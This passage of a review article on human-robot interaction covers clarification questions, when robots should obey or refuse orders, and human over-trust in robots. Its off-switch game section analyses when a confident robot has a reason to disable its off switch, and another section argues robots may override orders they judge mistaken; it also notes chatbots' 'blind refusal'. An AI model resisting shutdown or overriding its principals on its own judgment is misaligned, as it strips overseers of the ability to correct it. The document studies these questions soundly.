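| Information gain, with memorability to break ties | 88.5% | 1.36 |

People found the questions easier to answer when the model chose one feature to ask about than when it could ask anything, but the robot found the right object less often. "Which color book would you like?" is simple, but the person may not know which colours are available or may name one that fits two books. The new system instead asked people to choose between "the red, orange or white one".

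The experiment doesn't show how much the memorability ranking helped, because it didn't test information gain alone. The system uses the ranking only to break ties in information gain, and its formula assumes that people always answer correctly. If one of the four mugs is red and the others are white, asking about colour yields 0.81 bits of information and asking about material yields 1 bit. The system would ask about material, although people ranked it well below colour for cups. Bıyık and colleagues' formula would score colour higher if it had a realistic error rate for each feature.

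The tests were also easier than real use. In every scene, a single question about the right feature could identify the object, and the researchers left out objects the model had failed to detect.

### When the request is vague

An order like "tidy the desk" has too many possible outcomes for the robot to list. *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for such requests, unrelated to the earlier system of the same name that sorts commands. It asks questions such as whether the books should go on the shelf or stay on the table. When it judges that it has enough information, it writes a description of the result and generates a picture of the tidied desk for the person to check. If the picture is wrong, the conversation continues.

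Six people tried CLARA on three scenes and compared it with Gemini 2.0, which produced a picture straight from the vague request. They rated how well each picture matched their intention, giving CLARA 2.90 out of 5 and Gemini 1.40. Gemini's score rose to 2.97 when it received the description CLARA had worked out by asking questions, so the questions probably account for most of the difference. The models date from early 2025, no robot moved anything, and 2.90 is still a modest score. But a picture can reveal a misunderstanding that neither the person nor the robot thought to ask about, such as a robot's plan to throw away a receipt.

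### Three kinds of question

A robot learning a task can ask about more than which option someone wants. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, compare three kinds of question:

- In a label question, the robot carries out a movement and asks whether it was right.
- In a demonstration question, it sets up a situation and asks the person to show it what to do.
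- In a feature question, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the height matters when pouring.

In a study of what people ask when learning a task, twelve people watched videos of four unfamiliar tasks, such as stacking coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, and then questioned the experimenter. They asked about 41 questions each, of which 82% were feature questions, 14% label questions and 4% demonstration questions. Most were yes/no questions, and people often picked up or pointed at objects while asking. Robots can do the same, so they don't have to describe something like the angle of a gripper in words.

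In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink. Simon asked two scripted questions about each task.

| Kind of question | Time to ask | Time to answer | Voted smartest | Voted easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 | 10 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 | 3 |
| Feature | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 | 5 |

Label questions were quick to answer but slow to ask, because Simon had to perform the whole movement first, so in total they took about as long as feature questions. The differences in ease weren't statistically significant. Some people had trouble understanding the feature questions; excluding those people, the average answer took 4.1 seconds. Simon always used the same task for each kind of question, so the votes may partly reflect the tasks rather than the questions.

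Cakmak and Thomaz recommend using mainly feature questions, although these are the hardest for a robot to generate in a form people understand. When a person answers "no" to a label question, the robot can't tell which part of the movement was wrong, so they suggest the robot could perform a small part at a time and check each one. Label questions can also lead to damage because the robot has to act before it asks. For example, it might put a metal bowl in the microwave and switch it on before asking "Like this?" A feature question, such as "Does it matter what the bowl is made of?", is safe, and the answer will also help with later orders.

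### Wording a request so that someone can act on it

Sometimes the robot knows what has to happen and needs a person to do it, perhaps someone who has never seen the robot before. In 2014, Tellex and colleagues proposed a method for this called inverse semantics. Instead of working out what a person's words mean, the robot looks for the words λ that are most likely to make the listener carry out the right action *a*\* in the scene *s*:

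$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_\lambda P(a^* \mid \lambda, s)$$

Suppose the robot needs the blue mug and there are three mugs in the room. "Please hand me the mug" describes the action correctly, but a listener might pick the right mug only a third of the time. "Please hand me the blue mug by the sink" is longer but far more likely to work.

*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) describes and adapts three versions of Tellex and colleagues' method. In S0, the robot just says "Help me". In S1, it finds words that match the action and the scene but doesn't consider how someone might misunderstand them. In S2, it also models the listener, so it adds detail when a shorter request would be ambiguous.

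All three treat every listener alike. Ekpo and colleagues tested listeners who knew different things, using a browser game with 240 participants. Some participants wrote requests on behalf of a robot, for example to connect two of its parts, and others tried to carry them out without asking questions. "Expert" listeners saw information, such as the names of the parts, that "novices" didn't. Among 321 requests that went to both groups, experts succeeded 76.9% of the time and novices 60.1%, even though the writers knew what information listeners might lack.

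The gap was largest in the repair task, where the parts had invented names such as "Vornak".

| Wording of the repair request | Experts succeeded | Novices succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the parts only | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and visible descriptions | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Visible descriptions only | 85.7% | 68.8% |

The writers chose their own wording, so those who described the parts may have written clearer requests in other ways too. But a name that isn't marked on the part doesn't help someone who doesn't know it. The gap was much smaller, and not significant, when the task was to find an object in a building, where novices could find some of the missing information by walking around. Ekpo and colleagues therefore advise robots to prioritise information the listener can't easily find alone.

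Current language models have the same difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each wrote eight requests. Experts succeeded on these 73.9% of the time and novices 57.5%. The models weren't told which kind of listener would receive their requests, and these trials ran separately from those with human writers, so the results don't show whether models or humans write better requests.

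When Ekpo and colleagues used versions of S1 and S2 to choose among the human-written requests, S1's choices worked for 87.5% of experts and 25% of novices, while S2's worked for 62.5% of each group. Each method chose only eight requests, so the exact figures mean little. They do illustrate the risk that a robot modelling an average listener will help novices but work less well for people who already know the parts.

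### When to ask

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied when a robot should ask about a person's belongings. Eighteen people wore smart glasses that shared their view with a robot while they put away household objects in a mock home. In one round, they decided what to tell the robot. In another, the robot asked questions after they had finished, and in a third, it asked while they handled the objects. The robot could ask up to three questions about each of five objects. Participants rated several burdens from 1 to 7, with 7 the heaviest.

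| | User decides what to teach | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| People who liked it best | 2 | 5 | 11 |

The robot's questions clearly saved people from having to work out what to teach, but overall workload hardly changed. When the robot asked during the task, people didn't have to recall what they had done. Asking then may also have interrupted them more, but the evidence is weak because a test across all three conditions found no significant difference. One participant complained that the robot was still asking about the first object after they had moved on to others. Another preferred a few interruptions to worrying afterwards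 about what the robot had missed.

These results seem to conflict with earlier research on interruptions. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bailey and colleagues found that interrupting people in the middle of a computer task made them slower, more anxious and more prone to errors than interrupting them at a natural break. Mannem and colleagues found that people gave lower usability ratings to robots that interrupted them. The difference may be partly because Hu and colleagues' robot asked about the object in the person's hand, so answering required little change of attention. Tidying also involves no time pressure and a pause does no harm, whereas people would probably feel differently about being interrupted while draining a pan of boiling water.

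Evidence also conflicts on who should be in charge. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, compared robots that asked at every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher invited a question. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* summarises the results, saying that constant questions made the interaction unpleasant and that letting the teacher trigger them worked better. Yet most of Hu and colleagues' participants liked it least when they had to lead the teaching. The two findings are compatible if people want to control when they answer but don't want to work out what the robot needs to know. A robot could show that it has a question and wait for a convenient moment. This works for learning where the cups belong, but a question about an unclear order has to come before the robot does anything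 irreversible, even if the moment is inconvenient.

In a study by Terashima and colleagues, customers in a mock restaurant could start an exchange more simply, by pressing a single button on a tablet when a robot waiter made a mistake. The button signaled only that something had gone wrong, and a language model inferred the mistake. The robot delivered the right order in 21 of 38 trials without the button and 43 of 50 with it. Average anxiety fell from 3.1 to 2.2 out of 5.

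The button accounts for only part of the improvement. It corrected eight of the 50 orders, so the robot would still have got 35 (70%) right without it, compared with 55% in the other trials, which involved different customers. The lower anxiety may also be partly due to better service. Some customers didn't notice the robot's mistakes, even though they were watching it closely at an event. Pressing a button takes very little effort, but it gives the robot as little information as a bare "no".

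Evidence on how long a question should be is also mixed. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh's participants ranked long questions that mentioned several features as the hardest, while Ekpo and colleagues' novices did better with more description. This is probably because the listeners differed in what they could already see. A colour is enough to choose between three books in plain view, but someone who has never heard of a Vornak needs to know what it looks like.

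### How questions go wrong

The wording of a question can push people towards an answer. Cakmak and Thomaz found that people add "right?" when they strongly expect a yes. A robot that does the same may get a yes from someone who isn't really listening. Suppose the robot is 60% sure that the person wants the blue mug, and that people confirm a correct guess 98% of the time. If they also confirm 5% of wrong guesses, a yes raises the robot's confidence to 97%. If "The blue one, right?" makes them confirm 40% of wrong guesses, a yes should raise it to only 79%. A robot that doesn't account for its wording will be overconfident. Some questions also suggest that the robot is willing to do something it should refuse.

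Questions can contain unfounded assumptions too. Hu and colleagues instruct their system to ask "What do you usually drink from this cup?" and avoid "Why do you only use it for water?", which treats a guess as a fact.

A question can also leave out the right answer. If the person's mug is in the dishwasher and the robot asks, "The red, white, blue or green one?", they may settle for the nearest match, and the robot will record a preference they don't have. Calculating information gain doesn't reveal this problem, because the calculation assumes that the right mug is among the candidates. A simple remedy is for the robot to include Ren and colleagues' "an option not listed here" when it reads the choices aloud.

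Yes/no questions can leave out the right answer in the same way. When Simon asked about pouring cereal, one participant said yes but later explained that the movement would work only with a full box. Others kept their answers short because they doubted the robot would understand anything longer. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that robots should be able to interpret answers like "sometimes", and people also need to know they can give such answers.

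Finally, a robot can ask so often that people stop thinking about their answers. Cakmak and Thomaz report from earlier work that people sometimes ignore a robot's questions, especially bad ones. Something similar may have happened with the questionnaires in Ekpo and colleagues' study, where participants rated their workload on six scales after every trial. In 206 of 556 questionnaires, they left all six scales at the starting position. Some may have meant those ratings, but many were probably clicking through without thinking.

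Careless answers quickly cancel out the benefit of asking more. If people get 2% of evenly balanced yes/no questions wrong, each answer provides 0.86 bits, and three provide about 2.6. If frequent questions push the error rate to 20%, ten answers provide only about 2.8 bits. Repeating a question doesn't help much either, because someone who says yes automatically will probably say yes again. If the robot treats the two answers as independent, it will become more confident without learning anything.

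## When a robot should obey, question or refuse an order

A robot may have good reason not to carry out an order, even when it knows exactly what the person has asked for. Suppose an elderly man says, "Bring me the pills from the bathroom", and there are three boxes in the cabinet. A robot that follows his words will bring all three, while one that follows his intention will bring only the blood-pressure tablets, because he takes one every evening. But he has forgotten that he took this evening's tablet an hour ago, and a second one could make him faint. A robot that serves his interest will remind him before it hands anything over.

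A robot needs more knowledge to follow a man's intention than his literal order, and more still to serve his interest, so it has more chances to be wrong. It has to know his habits to work out what he intends, and it has to judge what is good for him to serve his interest. That judgment could be wrong if, for example, his doctor doubled his dose this morning. Reminding him that he has already taken a tablet would do little harm, because he could explain and take another. If the robot hid the box, he would have no chance to correct its mistake.

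### The off-switch game

A robot that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot would have a reason to let them.

In their model, the robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling the switch. It can announce the action and wait, in which case the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Or it can switch itself off. Being off is worth 0. The argument has four premises:

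1. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person.
2. The robot doesn't know whether U is positive or negative.
3. The person does know, and presses the switch only if U is negative.
4. Waiting costs nothing, and the person's decision is the only new information the robot can get.

If all four hold, the robot should wait. It then gets U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative, which on average is at least as good as the better of the other two options:

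$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Suppose a robot is about to recycle a pile of papers. Recycling them has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20, because the pile may contain something important.

| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Recycles the papers at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
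| Waits for a person who always judges rightly | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Waits for a person who errs at rate *e* | 6 − 14*e* |

In the last row, the person blocks a good action or allows a bad one with probability *e*, so the value of waiting is 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*. Waiting is better than doing nothing as long as *e* is below 6/14, or about 0.43, so the robot should consult even someone who is wrong 40% of the time.

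This wide margin depends on how unsure the robot is. If it were 95% sure that the papers were rubbish, recycling them at once would be worth 8.5 and waiting would be worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. Waiting would then be better only if the person erred less than about 9.5% of the time. A robot with no doubt would have a reason to bypass anyone who ever made a mistake. Sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

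They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the action's real value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random.

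Making a robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot that ignores what it knows about people will accept correction but be bad at choosing what to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the resulting loss grew as the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Objections to the game

As a robot learns, it becomes more certain and has less reason to wait. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. People most need the off switch when a robot is confident and wrong, which can easily happen if its model of the person is wrong. One reply is that a robot no longer needs supervision once it has learned a person's wishes correctly, but this doesn't cover the robot that has learned them incorrectly. The incentive to wait in the game therefore can't replace a switch that the robot is unable to disable.

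Premise 3 is also doubtful, because the person may not know enough to judge. Someone in the next room can't tell whether the pile contains a passport. If the robot has seen the passport, the person's permission adds little, and the robot would do better to mention the passport before acting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who see only part of the situation.

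Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in premise 4. If the robot has another way to learn what the action is worth, it may have a reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. They defend the game as a deliberately simple model, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and expect its main lesson about uncertainty to carry over to more complicated cases. The lesson at least doesn't depend on assuming bell curves. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original's assumptions about beliefs and human error as typically unrealistic, but solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

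### When disobeying gives better results

The person in the off-switch game can only allow or stop an action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a series of orders to a robot that can do something else instead.

Suppose someone always wants the plates in the left-hand cupboard, but says "right" by mistake one time in five. A robot that obeys every order will put the plates in the correct cupboard 80% of the time, however long it works there. If it follows the majority of the last three orders instead, it will be correct 90% of the time, or 94% if it uses the last five, because correct orders usually outnumber mistaken ones.

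Milli and colleagues measure this benefit by the autonomy advantage, the extra reward that the robot earns by choosing for itself:

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\big]$$

"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that a robot that acts on its average estimate of a person's preferences is expected to serve that person at least as well as a robot that always obeys, provided its model of the person is correct. The two do equally well only if the first robot also always does what the person ordered, which is the best policy when the person never makes mistakes. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed most orders at first and disobeyed more as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. People who made more mistakes eventually gained more from the robot's disobedience, but the robot took longer to learn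 from them.

The result reverses if the robot can't represent what the person cares about. For example, the earlier robot couldn't tell whether a cup was wet. If 70% of the cups are dry and belong on the shelf, it will treat correct orders to put the wet ones on the rack as slips, and put every cup on the shelf. It will be right 70% of the time, while a robot that simply obeyed would be right every time. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

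A wrong estimate of how often the person makes mistakes did less damage. If the robot picks the reward function that makes the orders most likely, a wrong estimate only rescales the rewards, so the best action stays the same. The error could still affect when the robot asks questions.

Milli and colleagues' remedy is a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of its own estimate. For each order, the robot finds the reward function that best explains that order alone, and checks whether this function would have led it to choose the ordered action. If the robot has the right features, the check should nearly always succeed, because one order leaves the robot free to pick almost any reward function. If the check often fails, the robot is probably missing a feature, so it goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features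 were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

Ten orders may not be enough, however. If the missing feature matters in only one order in 20, there is a 60% chance that it won't matter in any of the first ten. The check can also fail when a feature the robot knows happens to explain the orders, as the laptop did in Bobu and colleagues' study. Milli and colleagues recommend giving robots more features rather than fewer, although extra features make such false explanations more likely.

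The model also leaves out how people respond to disobedience. Someone whose robot sometimes ignores orders may start giving different ones, or may prefer a robot that is slightly worse but predictable. The robot could also check before overriding an order, by saying, "You usually want these on the left. Did you mean the right?" Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience while their models of people are poor. That advice is sensible for low-stakes tasks such as putting things in cupboards, but a robot also needs grounds for refusing an order that could injure someone.

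### Conditions for accepting an order

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions an order should meet before a robot accepts it. Several examples in the table come from *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, a later paper by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, and from *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026).

| Condition | An order that fails it |
|---|---|
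| Knowledge: the robot knows how to do it | "Make a soufflé", when nobody has taught it to |
| Ability: it is physically able to do it | "Bring me a sandwich", when there are no ingredients |
| Timing: it can do it now | A patient asks a nurse robot for water while another patient is in distress |
| Role: it has a duty to do what this person asks | A stranger in the street says "follow me" |
| Permissibility: doing it breaks no rule | "Get me one more plank", when the nearest plank is in the neighbour's fence |

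Briggs and Scheutz wrote the last two conditions as logical rules. The robot adopts a goal if its relationship to the speaker obliges it to and no principle permits it to decline. In their example, a robot may decline anything that could harm someone, including itself. They tried the rules on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. When a person told it to walk forward off the edge of a surface, it refused and explained that there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. It walked only after the person promised to catch it and gave the order again.

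The exchange shows why a refusal should include a reason. Once the person knew why the robot had refused, they could offer a solution. But it also shows how easily someone can talk a robot out of a safety rule, since the robot accepted the person's promise without checking it. The demonstration used rules that the researchers had written by hand, so it doesn't show how well a robot would recognise danger in an unfamiliar kitchen.

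### Intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs show how a robot could justifiably refuse an order. If a blind person tells the dog to go and the dog notices a speeding car or a sudden drop, it disobeys. *See Spot Guide* (2024), which examines whether the four-legged robot Spot could guide blind people, calls this "intelligent disobedience" a critical safety skill but lists it only as "possible" for the robot. Researchers including Reuth Mirsky and Peter Stone have applied the idea to robots, and *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) extends it to artificial teammates in general.

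A guide dog has narrow authority. As *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) explains, the handler decides where to go, while the dog follows the path and avoids obstacles. The dog disobeys when it notices something the handler can't see, such as an approaching car, and continues toward the handler's destination once the car has passed.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* also describes a robot that refuses to fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic. The owner already knows about the drinking, so the robot is overruling the owner's choice about their own life rather than supplying a missing fact. Some owners might want the robot to do this and could arrange it in advance while sober. Without such an arrangement, the guide dog example doesn't justify the refusal.

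The same paper proposes that users should be able to override a robot's objection. This is reasonable if the user understands the objection and is the only one at risk. A blind person who can't hear an electric car might override a justified stop, so the robot should also say that a car is coming. An override should not work when the refusal protects someone else, such as a child standing behind a reversing wheelchair.

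### When a question sounds like consent

If an order is both ambiguous and wrong, a robot can do harm by asking what the person means. Suppose someone tells a robot to punch Sean, and the robot asks which of two Seans they mean. People expect questions to be relevant, so they infer that the robot would punch at least one Sean. If it then refuses to punch the Sean they name, it still hasn't ruled out punching the other.

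Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested this with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory with two computers. Half of the 58 participants saw a person tell Pepper to knock over "the computer", and Pepper ask whether to knock over the left one or the right one. The other half saw the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over". Before and after the video, participants rated on a seven-point scale how permissible it would be to knock over a computer, and how permissible the robot would consider it.

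Before the video, most people thought it was clearly wrong. Afterwards, both ratings rose by about one standard deviation more in the "knock over" group than in the "inspect" group. Pepper's question therefore seems to have both misled people about what the robot would do and made them more tolerant of the damage.

However, the two groups heard different orders as well as different questions. As Jackson and Williams acknowledge, people may have become more tolerant because they heard a person give the order, or because the survey kept mentioning the idea. A third group that heard the order without Pepper's question would have helped to settle this. The study also measured people's opinions straight after a short video, not what they would do.

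As a remedy, Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, have the robot simulate each reading of the order before it speaks, and discard any that it can't or mustn't carry out. What it says depends on how many are left:

- If none are left, it explains why it can't do any of them.
- If one is left, it says that it assumes the person meant that one, and starts.
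- If several are left, it asks about those only.

In an experiment with human participants, this approach reduced both problems. It also works well for the two bowls. A robot that knows metal is unsafe in a microwave would say that it assumes the person means the plastic bowl, without offering to heat the metal one. But the only safe reading may not be what the person meant. In the earlier soup example, the robot was 95% sure that the person meant the metal tin, so it would be assuming something it thought very unlikely. In such cases it should wait for a reply before it starts.

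### How to say no

Some questions express disapproval without suggesting that the robot might comply. Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which 58 people watched Pepper teach two people a board game. When one player left the room, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint or to check the absent player's wallet for money. Pepper responded with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!").

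People found the rebuke too harsh for the hint, and liked the robot less for it. There was weaker evidence that they found the question slightly too mild for the wallet, and they didn't like the robot significantly less for it. A robot that is unsure how serious a request is should therefore probably choose the milder response. Neither response changed how permissible people thought the request was. This suggests that a robot's reply affects that judgment by implying that the robot might comply, not by being a question.

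A robot may also have more than one reason to refuse. In a 2025 study by Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, 97 people watched someone tell a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee. For each of three orders, participants chose the best of four refusals. Out of 291 choices, they picked the refusal that gave only the moral reason 132 times and the one that added that the robot might fail 126 times. They picked the one that gave no reason 20 times and the one that mentioned only the risk of failure 13 times. Their preferences hardly varied with how harmful or difficult the action was.

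A robot that says only "I can't throw accurately" implies that it would throw the coffee if it could. Briggs and Scheutz's early system could have given a similar impression, because it checked whether the robot knew how to do something before it checked whether it should. If told to do something both wrong and unfamiliar, it would have said that it didn't know how. A robot should therefore check whether an action is permissible even when it already has another reason to refuse. However, Hanson and colleagues had told participants about the robot's abilities beforehand, so an explanation of what it couldn't do may have seemed less useful to them than it would to a new owner.

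In Kuzmenko and Shvai's *When Robots Say No* (2025), people rated a robot's responses to orders such as carrying an overloaded crate. People trusted the robot most when it refused but offered a safe alternative, such as fetching a trolley, and found it most empathic when it expressed concern about someone getting hurt.

Kuzmenko and Shvai used these ratings to build a simulator in which robots learn when to comply, refuse, ask or suggest something else. Removing dangerous actions from a robot's options eliminated unsafe compliance. Giving the robot a limited budget for violations made it more cautious, but it completed fewer tasks. In the simulator, explaining refusals also helped to maintain trust, but this is weaker evidence than the ratings because the formula for simulated trust already includes the effect of an explanation.

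Research on chatbots supports giving reasons for a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites a study by Wester and colleagues in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than refusals that informed or redirected them. It also cites evidence of "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get around a rule even when the rule is unjust or absurd. A household robot that behaved this way might refuse to break a window to free someone trapped behind it.

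Refusals can also change what people do. In an earlier experiment that Briggs and colleagues describe, people told a Nao robot to knock over towers of drink cans, including a red one that it had just finished building. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which protested about the red tower, acted distressed if people insisted, and gave in after three repeated requests. Nearly everyone who still had other towers standing sent the robot to one of those after it objected. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot gave in. Giving in does no harm when only cans are at stake, but a robot that did the same with hot coffee would teach people that they can overcome a refusal by repeating the order.

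## Over-trust: people relying on robots, and robots relying on people

Most of the safeguards described so far assume that a person will notice when the robot is wrong and that the robot will get a correct answer when it asks. The first assumption fails if people rely too much on the robot, and the second fails if the robot relies too much on people.

### Trust, reliance and over-trust

Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as swallowing the tablet a robot has brought without reading the label. Over-trust means relying on a robot, or on a person, more than their reliability warrants.

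The rule for when a robot should ask can be turned into a rule for when a person should check. Suppose a mistake costs *C*, checking costs *c* and always reveals the mistake, and the robot is wrong with probability *p*. Checking is worthwhile when *pC* is greater than *c*, but the person has to decide using their own estimate of the error rate, p̂. They rely on the robot too much when

$$\hat{p}\,C < c < p\,C$$

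For example, suppose we rate the effort of reading the label at 1 and the harm of taking the wrong medicine at 100 on the same scale, and the robot brings the wrong box 5% of the time. Not reading the label has an expected harm of 5, which is more than the effort of reading it, so the person should read it. Someone who believes the error rate is 0.5% expects a harm of 0.5 and doesn't bother.

This also helps explain why people's answers to trust questionnaires can differ from their behaviour. A trust questionnaire roughly measures p̂, but behaviour also depends on other factors, such as the effort of checking. Someone who correctly puts the error rate at 5% may still not read the label if their glasses are upstairs. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or explore what it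 can do. *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (Ahmad, Bernotat and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people under heavy mental load kept relying on an automated system although they trusted it less.

Researchers therefore often measure both. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) combines a questionnaire with puzzles on which a robot gives advice. The advice is wrong on five of the puzzles, and the researchers count how often people choose that same wrong answer. This helps separate people who followed the robot from people who made a different mistake.

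### Following a robot in a staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot they had just seen perform badly. According to Georgia Tech's news release about the study, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot throughout. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

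The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left the way they had come in, which was marked with exit signs. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those people not to follow it.

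In small follow-up studies, the robot failed in more obvious ways. With several volunteers, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. With six others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. According to Gizmodo, two of the six squeezed past the furniture into the room, two stood with the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. All six said later that they wouldn't trust the robot again.

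Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 people across all the studies followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three used the marked exit. Excluding the main experiment and the dark-room group leaves ten people, nine of whom followed a robot that had failed in some other way.

### Odd requests and locked doors

People have little time to think in an emergency, but Salem and colleagues (2015) studied a calmer situation, in which a Care-O-bot robot assisted visitors in a suburban house. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017) reports that people who met a faulty version of the robot rated it less reliable, competent and trustworthy than people who met a working one. Yet more than half of the participants complied with the robot's odd requests, such as to pour orange juice over a plant. *Piggybacking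 Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) adds that people were less willing to do things they couldn't undo.

Booth and colleagues ran an experiment on people who didn't know they were taking part. They left a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, where signs told residents not to let strangers in. A hidden operator steered the robot and made it ask passers-by to hold the door. In one version, the robot carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery for a company the researchers had invented.

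| What the robot asked for | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter the building | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter with a delivery | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

A box of cookies raised the share of individuals who let the robot in from 19% to 76%. Groups were far more likely than individuals to admit the robot when it had no cookies. When one person in a group asked whether it had a swipe card, the robot only repeated its request, and the group still let it in. Booth and colleagues suggest that people in groups may have suppressed their doubts or felt reassured by company. If the same happens at home, two people may supervise a robot less carefully than one.

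In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it. Booth and colleagues treat the link between mentioning a bomb and helping as a trend, because it wasn't statistically significant. The interview questions may explain part of the link, since the researchers asked people who had helped about their concerns, but asked those who hadn't helped why they refused.

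These people can hardly have believed the robot was harmless. Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as over-trust, but some people may have let the robot in out of politeness or amusement, and one woman said she did so only to share the video on Snapchat. People who rated their trust in autonomous systems higher were more likely to help, but the correlation was only 0.38, so the ratings accounted for about 15% of the variation in whether people helped.

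### When the robot contradicts someone's memory

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, asked what people would do if a care robot disagreed with their memory. In an online study, 176 people watched a video filmed from the viewpoint of a fictional user. The robot announces that it is 4 pm and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers the time as 5 pm. Participants then imagined being the user and chose what to do. Of these, 113 chose the robot's time, 53 chose the remembered time, one would have taken nothing, and nine gave other answers.

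The researchers also asked what had most likely caused the disagreement.

| Most likely cause, according to the participant | Participants | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 63 | 87% |
| The clocks had changed | 16 | 63% |
| The robot was faulty or had wrong information | 35 | 46% |
| Someone else had changed the robot's information | 35 | 34% |

Choosing the robot's time isn't necessarily over-trust. The video doesn't establish who was right, and a written schedule may well be more reliable than the character's memory. The choice is harder to defend in the last two rows, where 28 of the 70 people who blamed the robot or someone else's changes still chose the time they had reason to doubt. They may have assumed that taking a tablet an hour early would do no harm.

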